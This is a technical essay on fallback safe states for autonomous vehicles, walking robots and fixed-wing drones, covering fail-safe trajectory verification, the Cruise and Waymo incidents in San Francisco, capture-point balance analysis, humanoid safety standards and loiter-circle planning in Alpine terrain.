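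Doing this exactly would take too long in traffic, so they use a smaller set that a formula can describe. A state belongs to it if the car keeps one of two distances to the vehicle ahead. With $v$ for the car's speed, $a$ for its braking deceleration and $\delta$ for its reaction time, and with $v_b$ and $a_b$ for the speed and deceleration of the vehicle ahead, the distance it needs for braking is

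$$\Delta_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v^2}{2a}-\frac{v_b^2}{2a_b}+v\,\delta ,$$

provided that the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard as the car. The distance for swerving into the next lane is

$$\Delta_{\text{eva}}=v\,t_{\text{eva}}-\Delta s_b,\qquad t_{\text{eva}}=\sqrt{\frac{2d}{a_{\text{lat}}}}+\delta_{\text{steer}} ,$$

where $d$ is the sideways distance to the next lane, $a_{\text{lat}}$ the sideways acceleration, $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ the reaction time for steering and $\Delta s_b$ how far the vehicle ahead travels in the meantime if it brakes as hard as it can. The next lane must of course have room as well.

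Whether a car needs less distance to brake or to swerve depends on its speed. For example, a car might brake and swerve at 8 metres per second squared, react in 0.3 seconds and have to move 3.5 metres sideways to avoid a stationary obstacle. At 10 metres per second, it would need 9.3 metres to stop and 12.4 to swerve. At 20 metres per second, it would need 31 metres to stop but only 24.7 to swerve. On a fast road, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may therefore still be able to avoid it by swerving, as long as the next lane is free.

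An example from Pek and Althoff shows why the end of a plan matters. A car overtakes a slower vehicle and merges behind another one. They plan the manoeuvre in two ways, both lasting 3.5 seconds and free of collisions. One plan ends at 10.3 metres per second, inside the invariably safe set. The other ends 2.7 metres further on at 11.1 metres per second, outside the set, where the car is no longer guaranteed to stop in time if the vehicle ahead brakes hard. A planner that looked only 3.5 seconds ahead could not detect this difference in safety. Computing the set and checking the final state took less than 0.3 milliseconds, and a slower calculation showed that the boundary given by the formula was at most 3.1 metres from the true one.

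### Fail-safe trajectories

Pek and Althoff later built a complete safety layer on this set in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*. The car's main planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what other road users will most likely do. The safety layer then looks for the time-to-react, the last moment on that trajectory when an escape is still certain to exist. From that point it plans a fail-safe trajectory, which avoids a collision whatever the others legally do and ends in the invariably safe set.

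The car may follow the planner's proposal only as far as the time-to-react, and only if the fail-safe trajectory is ready. If the next check fails, the car follows the fail-safe trajectory it already has. The proof uses the same induction as Simplex and gatekeeper, with a stationary car as the base case. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) presents a planner for automated driving that goes a little further, requiring every component that proposes a manoeuvre to supply a fail-safe trajectory with it.

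Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The worst case is much milder than in the growing-disc model, so the car can drive at normal speed on a two-lane road.

The fail-safe planner ignores following vehicles in the car's current lane because the law requires them to keep their distance. It considers them only when the car changes lanes. If the car brakes hard and another vehicle hits it from behind, Pek and Althoff regard the other driver as the cause of the collision.

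Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second with another vehicle 10 metres behind. The growing-disc model treats this state as unsafe, but the traffic rules allow the car to brake at full force. If it does, a driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react will hit it, because even with equally good brakes that driver needs a gap of 22.5 metres. The collision doesn't contradict the theorem, because the driver behind was following too closely.

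The 2018 method treats hidden traffic similarly. It places stationary obstacles, instead of growing discs, at the edge of the car's view. This guarantees that the car can stop within the distance it can see, but not that it can stop in time if somebody comes out from behind a lorry.

If another road user breaks the rules while the car is carrying out a verified plan, the verification no longer holds. *Enhancing motion safety by identifying safety-critical passageways* (Pek, Koschi and colleagues, 2017) therefore divides an overtaking manoeuvre into stretches. Between a point of no return and a point of guaranteed arrival, the car has no guarantee of safety if such a violation occurs. The planner tries to keep that stretch short.

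### What the test drives measured

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW. In one, they deliberately gave it a bad planner, which chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. The planner ignored a foam car and accelerated towards it, and the safety layer stopped the BMW just in front of it. In another experiment, a simulated vehicle cut in and braked, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. The BMW avoided a collision in all 127 experiments.

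The researchers also tested how often the layer would interfere in ordinary traffic. A human drove the BMW four times along a 17-kilometre route near Munich, and afterwards the program checked the recorded data as if the driver's commands had come from a planner. On the drive with the most interventions, it made 6,157 checks and found a fail-safe trajectory in 98.36 per cent of them. About half of the 101 failures justified an intervention, and the rest were false alarms, mostly because the program did not yet include the rules on right of way. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 per cent.

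In 26 of the roughly 47 justified interventions, the human test driver was too close to the vehicle in front. The proof depends on other drivers keeping a safe distance, and this driver repeatedly failed to do so on an ordinary afternoon, which suggests that the traffic behind an automated car may also follow too closely.

The experiments also tested whether the car could stop, not what happened around it afterwards. In one, a foam pedestrian blocked the lane, and the BMW swerved into the lane to its left, passed the pedestrian and stopped there. This is a complete success on a test track, but in a city the car would be standing in a traffic lane, and somebody would have to decide what it does next.

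### San Francisco, October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light changed, both cars drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, where a pedestrian was crossing against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and its driver left the scene.

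Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into a single sequence of events.

| Time from impact | Robotaxi's speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 s | 5.5 mph | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 s | 13.5 mph | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
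| −2.9 s | 17.6 mph | The Nissan hits her in the next lane |
| −0.78 s | 18.4 mph | She enters the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 s | 19.1 mph | The system sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 s | 18.6 mph | The front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 s | | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s | 0 mph | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s | | It starts to pull over, with her underneath |
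| 5.8 s | | It registers wheel slip and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 s | 0 mph | It stops for good |

The robotaxi dragged her about 20 feet between the two stops, at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with severe injuries. The robotaxi might have continued for up to 100 feet if her legs had not caused the wheel slip.

Exponent concluded that braking when she entered the lane would have avoided the impact. At 18.4 miles per hour, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 4.2 metres. She was 6.6 metres away, which left slightly less than 0.3 seconds to react, but the system took about half a second to send the braking command.

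The pullover was the car's attempt to reach a minimal risk condition. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent traced the decision to three errors. The system did not detect the woman's location, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and incorrectly estimated the car's position. It therefore classified the crash as a side impact and kept driving instead of making an emergency stop. No hardware or software had malfunctioned. Exponent also conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and not driven on without investigating.

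The assumption that a stopped car can safely move to a better place failed here. A proof like Pek and Althoff's would not have helped, because it requires the car to detect every obstacle within its field of view. The pedestrian was under the car, where the car's body blocked the lidar. A side camera showed her legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them after the collision.

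Koopman concludes that after a collision the car should know the position of every pedestrian, including anyone who may be underneath, before it moves. He also recommends a short wait for remote staff. In this case the wait would have been very short, because Cruise's remote operators were connected within five seconds of the impact, about three seconds after the car first stopped. They had seen the woman on the bonnet, but by then the car was already pulling over.

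Koopman suspects that the car hurried to pull over because its design was influenced by public criticism of earlier robotaxis, which had stopped and blocked traffic. If he is right, Cruise created a worse problem by fixing one fault of the simple stop. He recommends treating both reports as the most favourable account of Cruise that their authors could give, though even so, what they say about the pullover is damaging. California suspended the company's permits on 24 October, partly because of a dispute over whether Cruise had told regulators about the dragging.

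### San Francisco, December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Traffic lights went out across the city. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several Waymo robotaxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

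The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Smart Cities Dive explains that a car could also request confirmation from Waymo's staff that its choice was safe. Normally few cars send requests at once, but that evening Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them. In a statement quoted by Hoodline (2025), Waymo acknowledged a backlog that led to "response delays contributing to congestion on already-overwhelmed streets".

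An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. If twenty people answer requests and each request takes half a minute, together they can handle 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, hardly any car waits. At 50 a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a car that joins the queue has to wait seven and a half minutes. The size of the fleet limits the queue, since a waiting car sends no further requests, but every waiting car may be blocking a junction.

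In this case each stop was harmless enough on its own, but the assumption that stops are short and independent failed. A power cut affects all the cars in a district at once, and the first cars to stop make the streets harder for the rest to cross. The usual proofs cover only a single car, which they allow to remain at rest forever, and don't account for a hundred copies of it doing the same.

Waymo suspended its service that evening. A spokesperson told Mission Local (2025) that the company wanted to keep riders safe and give emergency crews clear access. Waymo instructed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, and by Sunday afternoon the fleet was driving again. It also announced a software update that gives the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should reduce requests in the next blackout, but a single event such as an earthquake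 or a mobile network failure could again stop many cars.

### Fire engines and railway lines

Before the October crash, Cruise was in conflict with San Francisco over robotaxis that obstructed emergency crews and clogged streets. Koopman mentions many such incidents. He also lists an August 2023 collision with a fire engine that injured a robotaxi passenger, after which the state asked Cruise to scale back its operations. That was an ordinary collision between two vehicles, but a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire engine may do serious harm without any contact.

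Counting only collisions would leave out the effect of a car that blocks an ambulance for ten minutes. It rests on the false assumption that a stationary car affects only those who might run into it. A car that stops on a level crossing poses a different problem because the train may be unable to stop, as in the railway example behind passive friendly safety.

To include such harms in a proof, the designers would have to remove places such as level crossings, junctions and fire station exits from the set of safe stopping states. This is easy for fixed places that can be marked on a map. It is harder for streets that a fire engine might need, because a car that stops safely at nine o'clock may block a fire engine five minutes later. The car must then be able to move again, although stopping was supposed to make that unnecessary.

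### Do the rules ask for a suitable place?

J3016 is a vocabulary and by its own terms imposes no requirements. Later definitions differ in a small but important way. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), from the British standards body BSI, refers to reducing the risk of a collision "or other loss", which could include a delayed ambulance. On 11 December 2025, nine days before the San Francisco blackout, an industry group published SAE International's *AVSC Information Report on Automated Driving System-Dedicated Vehicle (ADS-DV) Stopped Conditions* (2025), which classifies the ways a driverless vehicle can be stopped. It also defines terms without imposing obligations.

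Early binding rules mainly required cars to stop. California's 2012 law on autonomous vehicles required a car to be able to come to a complete stop if its technology failed and the operator did not take over, but it did not specify where. The original 2021 version of UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping on motorways, required the car to slow down and stop in its lane if the driver did not respond. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 instead starts from the general standard that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such a driver would presumably not stop on a level crossing if there was any alternative.

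The US federal road safety agency became involved in the Cruise case after the crash, through compulsory crash reports and a recall of 950 vehicles. Such measures can remove a dangerous manoeuvre from a fleet, but only after someone has been hurt or at least endangered.

Smith's proposal would set a firmer minimum: the car is expected to stop outside the active lanes unless the vehicle or the surroundings make that impossible. A company that calls its system level 4 would be promising to achieve this reliably, and could not use a poorly equipped car's limitations as an excuse. Smith admits that it is hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, since a brake actuator, for instance, might belong to either.

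The Cruise crash suggests an exception for cars that have had any contact with a person or an unidentified object. It seems better to require these cars to stay where they are until a human has looked. A rule that always rewarded leaving the lane would have favoured the pullover, because the software had classified the crash as a minor side impact. A car that has merely lost a sensor or reached the edge of its permitted area can reasonably be expected to clear the lane.

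Requiring the car to stop in a suitable place also makes the proof harder. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second through a tunnel without a shoulder, 2 kilometres from the exit. If stopping in the lane is acceptable, the fallback takes five seconds at a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared. If the car has to leave the tunnel first, the fallback takes at least 80 seconds, and the car needs working sensors, steering, a computer and a power supply throughout. The designers must either install a second set of these or accept that the car will stop in the tunnel after some failures.

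## Walking robots that fall when they are switched off

A two-legged robot falls over when it loses power. This is a problem because most machines perform an emergency stop by cutting the power. Brakes then lock the joints, and a robot arm bolted to the floor stays where it is. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, a report for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, Prather and Keller (2025) call this a very conventional safe state for fixed arms. They warn that a humanoid with its joints braked and its power off is not necessarily safe. Engineers have to assume that the pose in which it froze is unstable.

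These robots are also heavy. The average humanoid in the group's survey is 1.63 metres tall and weighs 66 kilograms. Digit 5, a warehouse robot from the American company Agility Robotics, is 1.81 metres tall and weighs 129 kilograms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Agility发布Digit 5人形机器人* (2026). If a robot of that height toppled like a rigid pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 metres per second.

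Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how a safety device caused such falls. An early version of the company's Digit robot had only a remote emergency stop, so the company added a safety controller outside the robot. If the controller and the robot lost communication, the robot fell.

### Where to put the foot

Even with its motors running, a walking robot may have to put a foot in the right place before it can stop. The linear inverted pendulum is the simplest model that shows where the foot must go. It concentrates the robot's mass at one point, the centre of mass, which moves at a constant height $h$ above flat ground. A weightless leg connects this point to the foot.

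Let $x$ be the horizontal position of the centre of mass, $v$ its speed and $p$ the position of the foot. The leg pushes along the line from the foot to the centre of mass. The vertical part of the push has to equal the robot's weight $mg$, because the height doesn't change. By similar triangles, the horizontal part is $mg(x-p)/h$. Dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

$$\ddot x=\omega^2(x-p),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{\frac{g}{h}} .$$

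The further the body gets from the foot, the harder the leg pushes it away. To see when the robot can still stop, combine position and speed into one quantity, $\xi = x+v/\omega$. Its rate of change is

$$\dot\xi = v+\frac{\ddot x}{\omega}=v+\omega(x-p)=\omega(\xi-p).$$

If the foot is at $\xi$, $\xi$ stays where it is. Since $v=\omega(\xi-x)$, the body moves towards $\xi$ and slows down as it approaches. If the foot is anywhere else, the distance between $\xi$ and the foot grows exponentially. This makes $\xi$ the capture point, which *Capturability-based Pattern Generation* (2018) defines as the point on the ground where the robot should step to come to a stop. The paper also extends the analysis to a body that rises and sinks, so that a robot can use the analysis on uneven ground.

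If a robot's centre of mass is 0.9 metres high and moves at 0.8 metres per second, then $\omega=\sqrt{9.81/0.9}\approx 3.3$ per second, and the capture point lies $0.8/3.3\approx 0.24$ metres ahead of the centre of mass. One second after the robot steps there, its centre of mass is moving at 3 centimetres per second and is less than a centimetre from the point above its foot. If the robot steps 3 centimetres short, the error doubles about every fifth of a second. After a second it would be 80 centimetres, and the robot would be toppling forward over its foot.

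Real feet make stopping easier because a robot can shift its weight between heel and toe, so the capture point only has to lie somewhere under the foot. A foot 24 centimetres long reaches 12 centimetres ahead of its middle. If the robot's body passes over the middle of the foot at 0.8 metres per second, the capture point is 12 centimetres beyond the toe, and the robot needs one more step. It could stop on that foot only if it were moving at less than 0.4 metres per second. Cutting the power prevents the robot from taking that step or using its ankle to shift its weight.

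### A horizon counted in steps

In *Capturability-based analysis and control of legged locomotion* (2012), Koolen and colleagues call a state N-step capturable if the robot can come to rest in $N$ steps or fewer without falling. The definition works backwards, like Pek and Althoff's calculation for cars. A state is one-step capturable if one step can take the robot to a state where it can stop without stepping again, two-step capturable if one step can take it to a one-step capturable state, and so on.

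In the pendulum model this becomes a short formula. Let $r$ be half the length of the foot, $L$ the longest step and $T$ the shortest time a step takes. Let $d_N$ be the furthest the capture point can lie ahead of the middle of the foot if the robot is to stop within $N$ steps. Without a step the limit is the toe, so $d_0=r$. If the robot needs a step, the best it can do meanwhile is to press on its toe. The distance from toe to capture point grows by a factor of $e^{\omega T}$ before the new foot lands, at most $L$ ahead of the old one. The new foot must then be close enough for the remaining $N-1$ steps to suffice, which gives

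$$d_N=r+\left(L+d_{N-1}-r\right)e^{-\omega T}.$$

The table uses the robot from the example, with a longest step of 50 centimetres and a shortest step time of 0.4 seconds.

| Steps allowed | Furthest capture point | Speed over the middle of the foot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 cm | 0.40 m/s |
| 1 | 25.3 cm | 0.84 m/s |
| 2 | 28.9 cm | 0.95 m/s |
| 3 | 29.9 cm | 0.99 m/s |
| no limit | 30.2 cm | 1.00 m/s |

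The last row is the edge of the viability kernel when the constraint is that the robot has not fallen. On that edge, the robot can stay up only by taking its longest steps as fast as it can, without ever stopping. Beyond the edge, a fall is inevitable.

A robot that checks two steps ahead therefore recognises nearly all the states from which it can avoid falling. The floor is always the same distance away, and each extra step adds only about a quarter as much to this set of states as the one before. No fixed look-ahead was enough for the robot on a line, because an object could always start further away than the planner looked.

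The pendulum model omits much, including the momentum of the swinging leg. *Stability region based analysis of walking and push recovery control* (2021) models the whole body, with its joint and motor limits, as it moves forwards and backwards. It finds considerably more states from which one step is enough than the pendulum model predicts. In that comparison, a monitor based on the pendulum model would be more cautious than necessary.

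### A biped in a crowd

A robot on wheels achieves passive safety by braking before anyone can reach it. For a walking robot, Bohórquez, Sherikov and colleagues (2016), in *Safe navigation strategies for a biped robot walking in a crowd*, instead require every plan to end with the capture point under a foot, without the robot touching anybody before then. Ending each plan this way keeps the robot upright and makes it passively safe. A robot that can stop can keep its balance indefinitely, but somebody may later walk into it.

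The controller makes a new plan every tenth of a second. Each plan ends in a stop, which the next plan postpones. If the controller finds no new plan that meets the conditions, the robot follows the last good one, stops and raises an alarm. The controller assumes that people keep walking at constant velocity, and it leaves a margin of a metre around each person. This is less conservative than modelling each person as a growing disc, although the margin does grow with time if the person's velocity is uncertain.

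Bohórquez and colleagues simulated a robot with the proportions of the Japanese humanoid HRP-2, walking at half a metre per second against a crowd of 8, 16 or 32 people who ignored it. They generated a hundred crowds for each crowd size and speed. Each run ended after twenty seconds, or earlier if the robot collided with someone or could no longer keep its balance.

In the first set of runs, the robot had the exact velocity of everyone in its field of view. To predict every collision within its horizon, it had to see as far as the combined distance it and an oncoming person could walk in that time. With a horizon of 1.8 seconds and people walking at 1.5 metres per second, that distance was 3.6 metres. When the robot could see that far, it predicted every failure a full horizon in advance and raised no false alarms. When it saw less, a longer horizon could make the results worse, because its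 plans didn't account for people it hadn't yet detected.

When the crowd walked at an ordinary 1 to 1.5 metres per second, the robot failed in more than half the runs because, even when it predicted a collision, it could not get out of the way fast enough.

### Falling or colliding

Sometimes the robot cannot both stay upright and avoid everybody. *Socially Acceptable Bipedal Robot Navigation via Social Zonotope Network Model Predictive Control* (2024) defines the two aims separately, as locomotion safety and navigation safety, and requires the planner to ensure both. Bohórquez and colleagues also rank the aims for cases when the robot cannot achieve both. Their controller satisfies the highest-ranked condition as far as it can, then uses any remaining freedom for the next one.

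They compared four strategies. The first two enforce passive safety strictly. Under the first, an emergency stop is final once it has begun, while under the second the robot keeps looking for a way to postpone the stop. The third gives top priority to feasible, balanced motion throughout the horizon, then to avoiding collisions, starting with the most imminent, and ranks being able to stop near the bottom. The fourth ranks dangers only by how soon they would occur, so the robot may dodge a person now with a movement that will make it fall a second later.

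The table shows how often the robot failed among 16 people walking at half a metre per second, with a horizon of 1.8 seconds.

| Strategy | Velocities known exactly | Velocities uncertain by 0.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop, final | 27% | 36% |
| Emergency stop, postponed where possible | 32% | 9% |
| Balance first, then the nearest collision | 19% | 2% |
| Nearest danger first | 21% | 13% |

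Three of the strategies did better when the robot knew less. The simulated people walked just as steadily in both columns, and only the robot's margins changed. Because the margins were wider for people further off, the robot presumably began to give way earlier. The 2 per cent therefore shows the benefit of a growing margin among people who walk in straight lines, but it is weak evidence about a crowd whose members change direction.

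The fourth strategy caused no collisions in the right-hand column. All its failures there were falls, which Bohórquez and colleagues describe as the robot deciding to fall instead of colliding.

The balance-first strategy did best, but it is not passively safe, because the robot may still be moving when someone collides with it, usually backwards, away from that person. Bohórquez and colleagues instead guarantee that any collision will be no faster than if the robot were standing still. This seems better for pedestrians, since collisions were also rarer.

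The failure rates count falls and collisions equally, and each simulation ends at the first of either. Bohórquez and colleagues leave what happens after a collision to later research, although a collision may cause a biped to fall or hit someone else. If a 70-kilogram person walking at 1.5 metres per second hit a stationary 60-kilogram robot and the two moved on together, their speed would be 0.8 metres per second. With the simulated robot's dimensions, this would put the capture point 23 centimetres ahead of its body, well past the toe. The robot would have to step to stay up and could step into another person, so standing still protects others much less when a robot can fall over.

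### Standards that assume a stable base

Most robot safety standards assume that a stopped robot stays still. Prather and Keller found only one standard, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots, that does not exclude robots that balance actively. Even that standard considers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far out. Other standards commonly require that a stop introduce no new hazards. A robot that swings its arms or takes a step to keep its balance may be unable to meet this requirement.

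The usual measure of reliability also suits walking robots badly. Safety functions on industrial robots typically have to reach performance level d, which means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. This works for a relay or a brake, but a walking robot can fall even when every component works, because its recovery from a stumble depends on how it was moving and what it stumbled over. The report concludes that nobody can eliminate the hazard of falling, only reduce the risk and assess what remains.

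ISO, the international standards organisation, is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. A separate ISO draft for industrial mobile robots in general leaves these robots out.

ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to the catalogue of Serbia's national standards institute. It is now a committee draft, which the ISO committee is reviewing and may still change. Novanta, which takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*. That would put publication around mid-2028, more than a year after the European Union's new Machinery Regulation takes effect. DIN's *prEN ISO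 25785-1* lists a parallel European project that began in January 2026. A US technical report on the same subject, ANSI/A3 TR R15.108, is in preparation. Agility Robotics contributes to or leads work on both the international standard and the American report, which would cover the robots it makes.

### Sitting down before the power goes off

Ordinary machine safety already includes the main alternative to an immediate power cut, the category 1 stop. Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains that this stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down and cuts the power only afterwards. Digit's emergency stop button keeps the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Agility also moved the safety computer on board, so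 a lost connection now leads to a controlled stop.

Commercial robots have used this, but Agility Robotics says it was not enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby. The company kept every deployed Digit behind physical barriers. Before the launch of Digit 5, Agility's Melonie Wise told Tech Briefs, in *Safety in Motion*, that there were "zero 'cooperatively safe' humanoid robots", meaning robots that can share a space with people without barriers.

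Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is supposed to be the first. When its sensors detect a person, the robot moves out of the way, stops or lowers itself into a seated position. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which it drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. The video shows that the robot can make this movement, but not how often it would succeed with a full load, on a slippery floor or after a push.

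A robot that sits or kneels in a stable posture stays there with its motors off, so this posture can serve as the invariant set in a fallback proof. To reach it, the robot must make a controlled descent, which requires power, working joints and an estimate of the robot's orientation. Suppose the robot needs two seconds to stop and sit down while a person approaches at 1.5 metres per second. The person covers 3 metres in that time. If the robot might topple at any point during the descent, it should begin while the person is still at least 3 metres plus its own height away, or 4.8 metres for Digit 5.

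Prather and Keller's report sketches a similar zone, with a radius equal to the robot's height and a shape that changes with its speed. When somebody enters the zone, the robot would stand nearly motionless with both feet on the ground, posed so that it would fall away from the person if the power failed. The report offers this as an illustration, not a requirement. It also suggests a test in which engineers knock the robot off balance, measure the force of its fall, and check whether it ends up in a safe posture, such as upright or curled up.

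As of September 2025, no standards body had published a test method specifically for humanoids, or one for checking a safety function that depends on balance. Researchers had tried many balance tests in the laboratory, but no standard included any of them. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards, although most of the studies dealt with physical safety.

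If the power fails mid-step, the robot can neither finish the step nor sit down. For such cases, Prather and Keller's report mentions soft contact points, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. It presents no trials of these measures on humanoids. A gantry could hold up an unpowered robot, but only where one is installed.

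## Fixed-wing aircraft in an Alpine valley: circling as the fallback

Unlike a walking robot, which can sit down before its motors switch off, a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, because its wings produce lift only while air flows over them. Its usual fallback is therefore to loiter in a circle.

### Every plan ends in a circle

An aircraft in unfamiliar surroundings learns about obstacles only as it approaches them. Its computer plans a few seconds ahead, then plans again with newer information once the aircraft has flown the first part of the plan. *Receding Horizon Path Planning with Implicit Safety Guarantees* (Schouwenaars, How and Feron, 2004) simulates how this can go wrong. The aircraft in the simulation flies at 2 to 4 metres per second, turns at up to 30 degrees per second, detects obstacles within 30 metres and plans six seconds ahead. On the way to its goal, it enters a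 dead-end corridor because the way in is clear. The corridor is too narrow for it to turn round, since its tightest turn at full speed has a radius of 7.6 metres, and it crashes 17 seconds after the start.

Schouwenaars and colleagues prevent this by requiring every plan to end in a left or right loiter circle entirely within space already known to be clear. With this rule, the aircraft stayed out of the dead end and reached its goal by another route in 33 seconds. When they made the dead end wide enough for a turn, the aircraft flew in and circled there without crashing, but it never reached the goal.

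The proof is the same induction as for the quadrotor, with the circle as the invariant set. The previous plan always remains available, which matters because the planner occasionally needed more than its allotted one second.

A program can check only a limited number of points on the circle. Schouwenaars and colleagues used eight, which are 5.8 metres apart on the largest circle. An obstacle narrower than that could stand undetected between two points, and the circle could also cut the corner of a wider one. They therefore enlarged every obstacle by a margin, about 2.5 metres for these numbers.

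Flight tests of the method were planned on a T-33 jet. Schouwenaars's 2006 doctoral thesis, *Safe trajectory planning of autonomous vehicles*, reports a test on an unmanned Boeing aircraft in partly unknown surroundings. It also extends the method to several aircraft, which plan in turn, each keeping clear of the latest plans and loiter circles of the others nearby.

### Why one lap is enough

Let $p(t)$ be the aircraft's position at time $t$, and let $\lambda$ be the time it takes to fly one lap. On a closed path,

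$$p(t+\lambda)=p(t)\quad\text{for all } t\ge 0 .$$

If one lap is free of collisions, every later lap is too. Any later moment is a whole number of laps plus a remainder $r$ shorter than the lap time $\lambda$, so the aircraft is then at $p(r)$, a position the planner has already checked.

Circling as a fallback assumes that the surroundings are the same on every lap. Mountains don't move, but another aircraft may cross the circle on the third lap after staying clear of it on the first two. The circling aircraft also needs enough energy for each lap.

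Wind can stop the loop from closing. An aircraft flying at 15 metres per second in a circle with a radius of 66.67 metres completes a lap in 28 seconds. If it holds a constant bank in a wind of 5 metres per second, it flies a circle relative to the air, but the air carries it 140 metres downwind on every lap. That is more than the width of the circle, so checking the first lap for collisions gives little assurance about the second.

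An autopilot can correct for drift by following a circle over the ground, but this takes a tighter turn on the downwind side. The sideways acceleration needed is the square of the ground speed divided by the radius, which is 3.4 metres per second squared in calm air and 6 when the aircraft flies downwind at a ground speed of 20 metres per second. If the aircraft can't manage more than 3.4, the smallest circle it can hold over the ground has a radius of about 119 metres. A planner that uses the tightest turn possible in calm air therefore leaves no margin for wind.

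### A band 70 metres thick

An aircraft in trouble near the ground can usually climb away, but in *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles*, Lim, Achermann and colleagues (2024) studied a case in which rules limit how high it can climb. European rules require small uncrewed aircraft to stay within 120 metres of the nearest point of the ground. Lim and colleagues also set a lower limit of 50 metres, which kept the aircraft above the trees in their flight test. They treat leaving this band in either direction as a collision, so in their study an inevitable collision state is one from which the aircraft will eventually come too close to the ground or break the height rule.

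Lim and colleagues' aircraft can climb at no more than 8.6 degrees, so it needs about 660 metres of horizontal distance to gain 100 metres of height. Many Alpine slopes are much steeper. When an aircraft flies towards one, a collision can become unavoidable long before it happens, and Lim and colleagues warn that a human operator may find it hard to correct the mistake.

The planner represents the band by two surfaces above an elevation map. For each point $m$ of the map, the lower surface, $D^-$, gives the lowest height at which the aircraft is at least 50 metres from all ground. The upper surface, $D^+$, does the same for 120 metres. These are distances to the nearest ground, which on a slope is off to one side. Above an even 45-degree slope, an aircraft 120 metres from the nearest ground is about 170 metres above the ground directly below it.

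A level circle has to stay above the lower surface and below the upper one all the way round. To test this quickly, Lim and colleagues check the whole disc inside the circle. With $R$ for the circle's radius, they compute

$$H^-(m)=\max_{\|m'-m\|\le R} D^-(m'),\qquad H^+(m)=\min_{\|m'-m\|\le R} D^+(m').$$

A circle centred at $m$ can be no lower than $H^-(m)$ and no higher than $H^+(m)$. If $H^+(m)>H^-(m)$, then $m$ is a valid loiter position, and the planner puts the circle halfway between the two heights. Using the disc instead of the circle makes the test slightly too strict. It may reject a circle round a small hill even though the aircraft would never fly over the top.

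On an even slope of 20 degrees, with $R=66.67$ metres, the circle can be anywhere from 78 to 103 metres above the ground at its centre, and the planner chooses 90. On a slope of 35 degrees the circle would have to be above 108 metres to clear the uphill side and below 100 to obey the rule on the downhill side, so no level circle fits. In general, a level circle fits on an even slope of angle $\alpha$ only if

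$$2R\sin\alpha < 120-50 ,$$

which for this radius means slopes of less than about 32 degrees.

### Three maps

Once the planner has found the valid positions, the operator only has to pick one as the centre of the destination circle. The aircraft may join the circle at any point and in either direction, so the operator does not have to choose a height or heading. A badly chosen heading could point the aircraft at a mountainside on arrival.

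The planner then searches for a path from the current circle to the new one. It grows a tree of random states, joins them with curves that respect the limits on turning and climbing, and keeps looking for shorter paths. The path has to stay within the band and end on a valid circle.

Lim and colleagues tested this on three maps of Swiss terrain, each 12.2 by 7.48 kilometres, and ran the planner fifty times on each.

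| Map | Share of valid loiter positions | Median time to first path |
|---|---|---|
| Sargans | 77% | 1.00 s |
| Dischma Valley | 79% | 0.90 s |
| Gotthard Pass | 73% | 9.72 s |

The planner found a path within 30 seconds in every run on a desktop processor. A slower computer would not make the aircraft less safe, because the aircraft can keep circling until the path is ready. On the Gotthard map, the planner was still finding shorter paths after 500 seconds. An aircraft could safely fly any of the earlier paths, but it would take longer to arrive.

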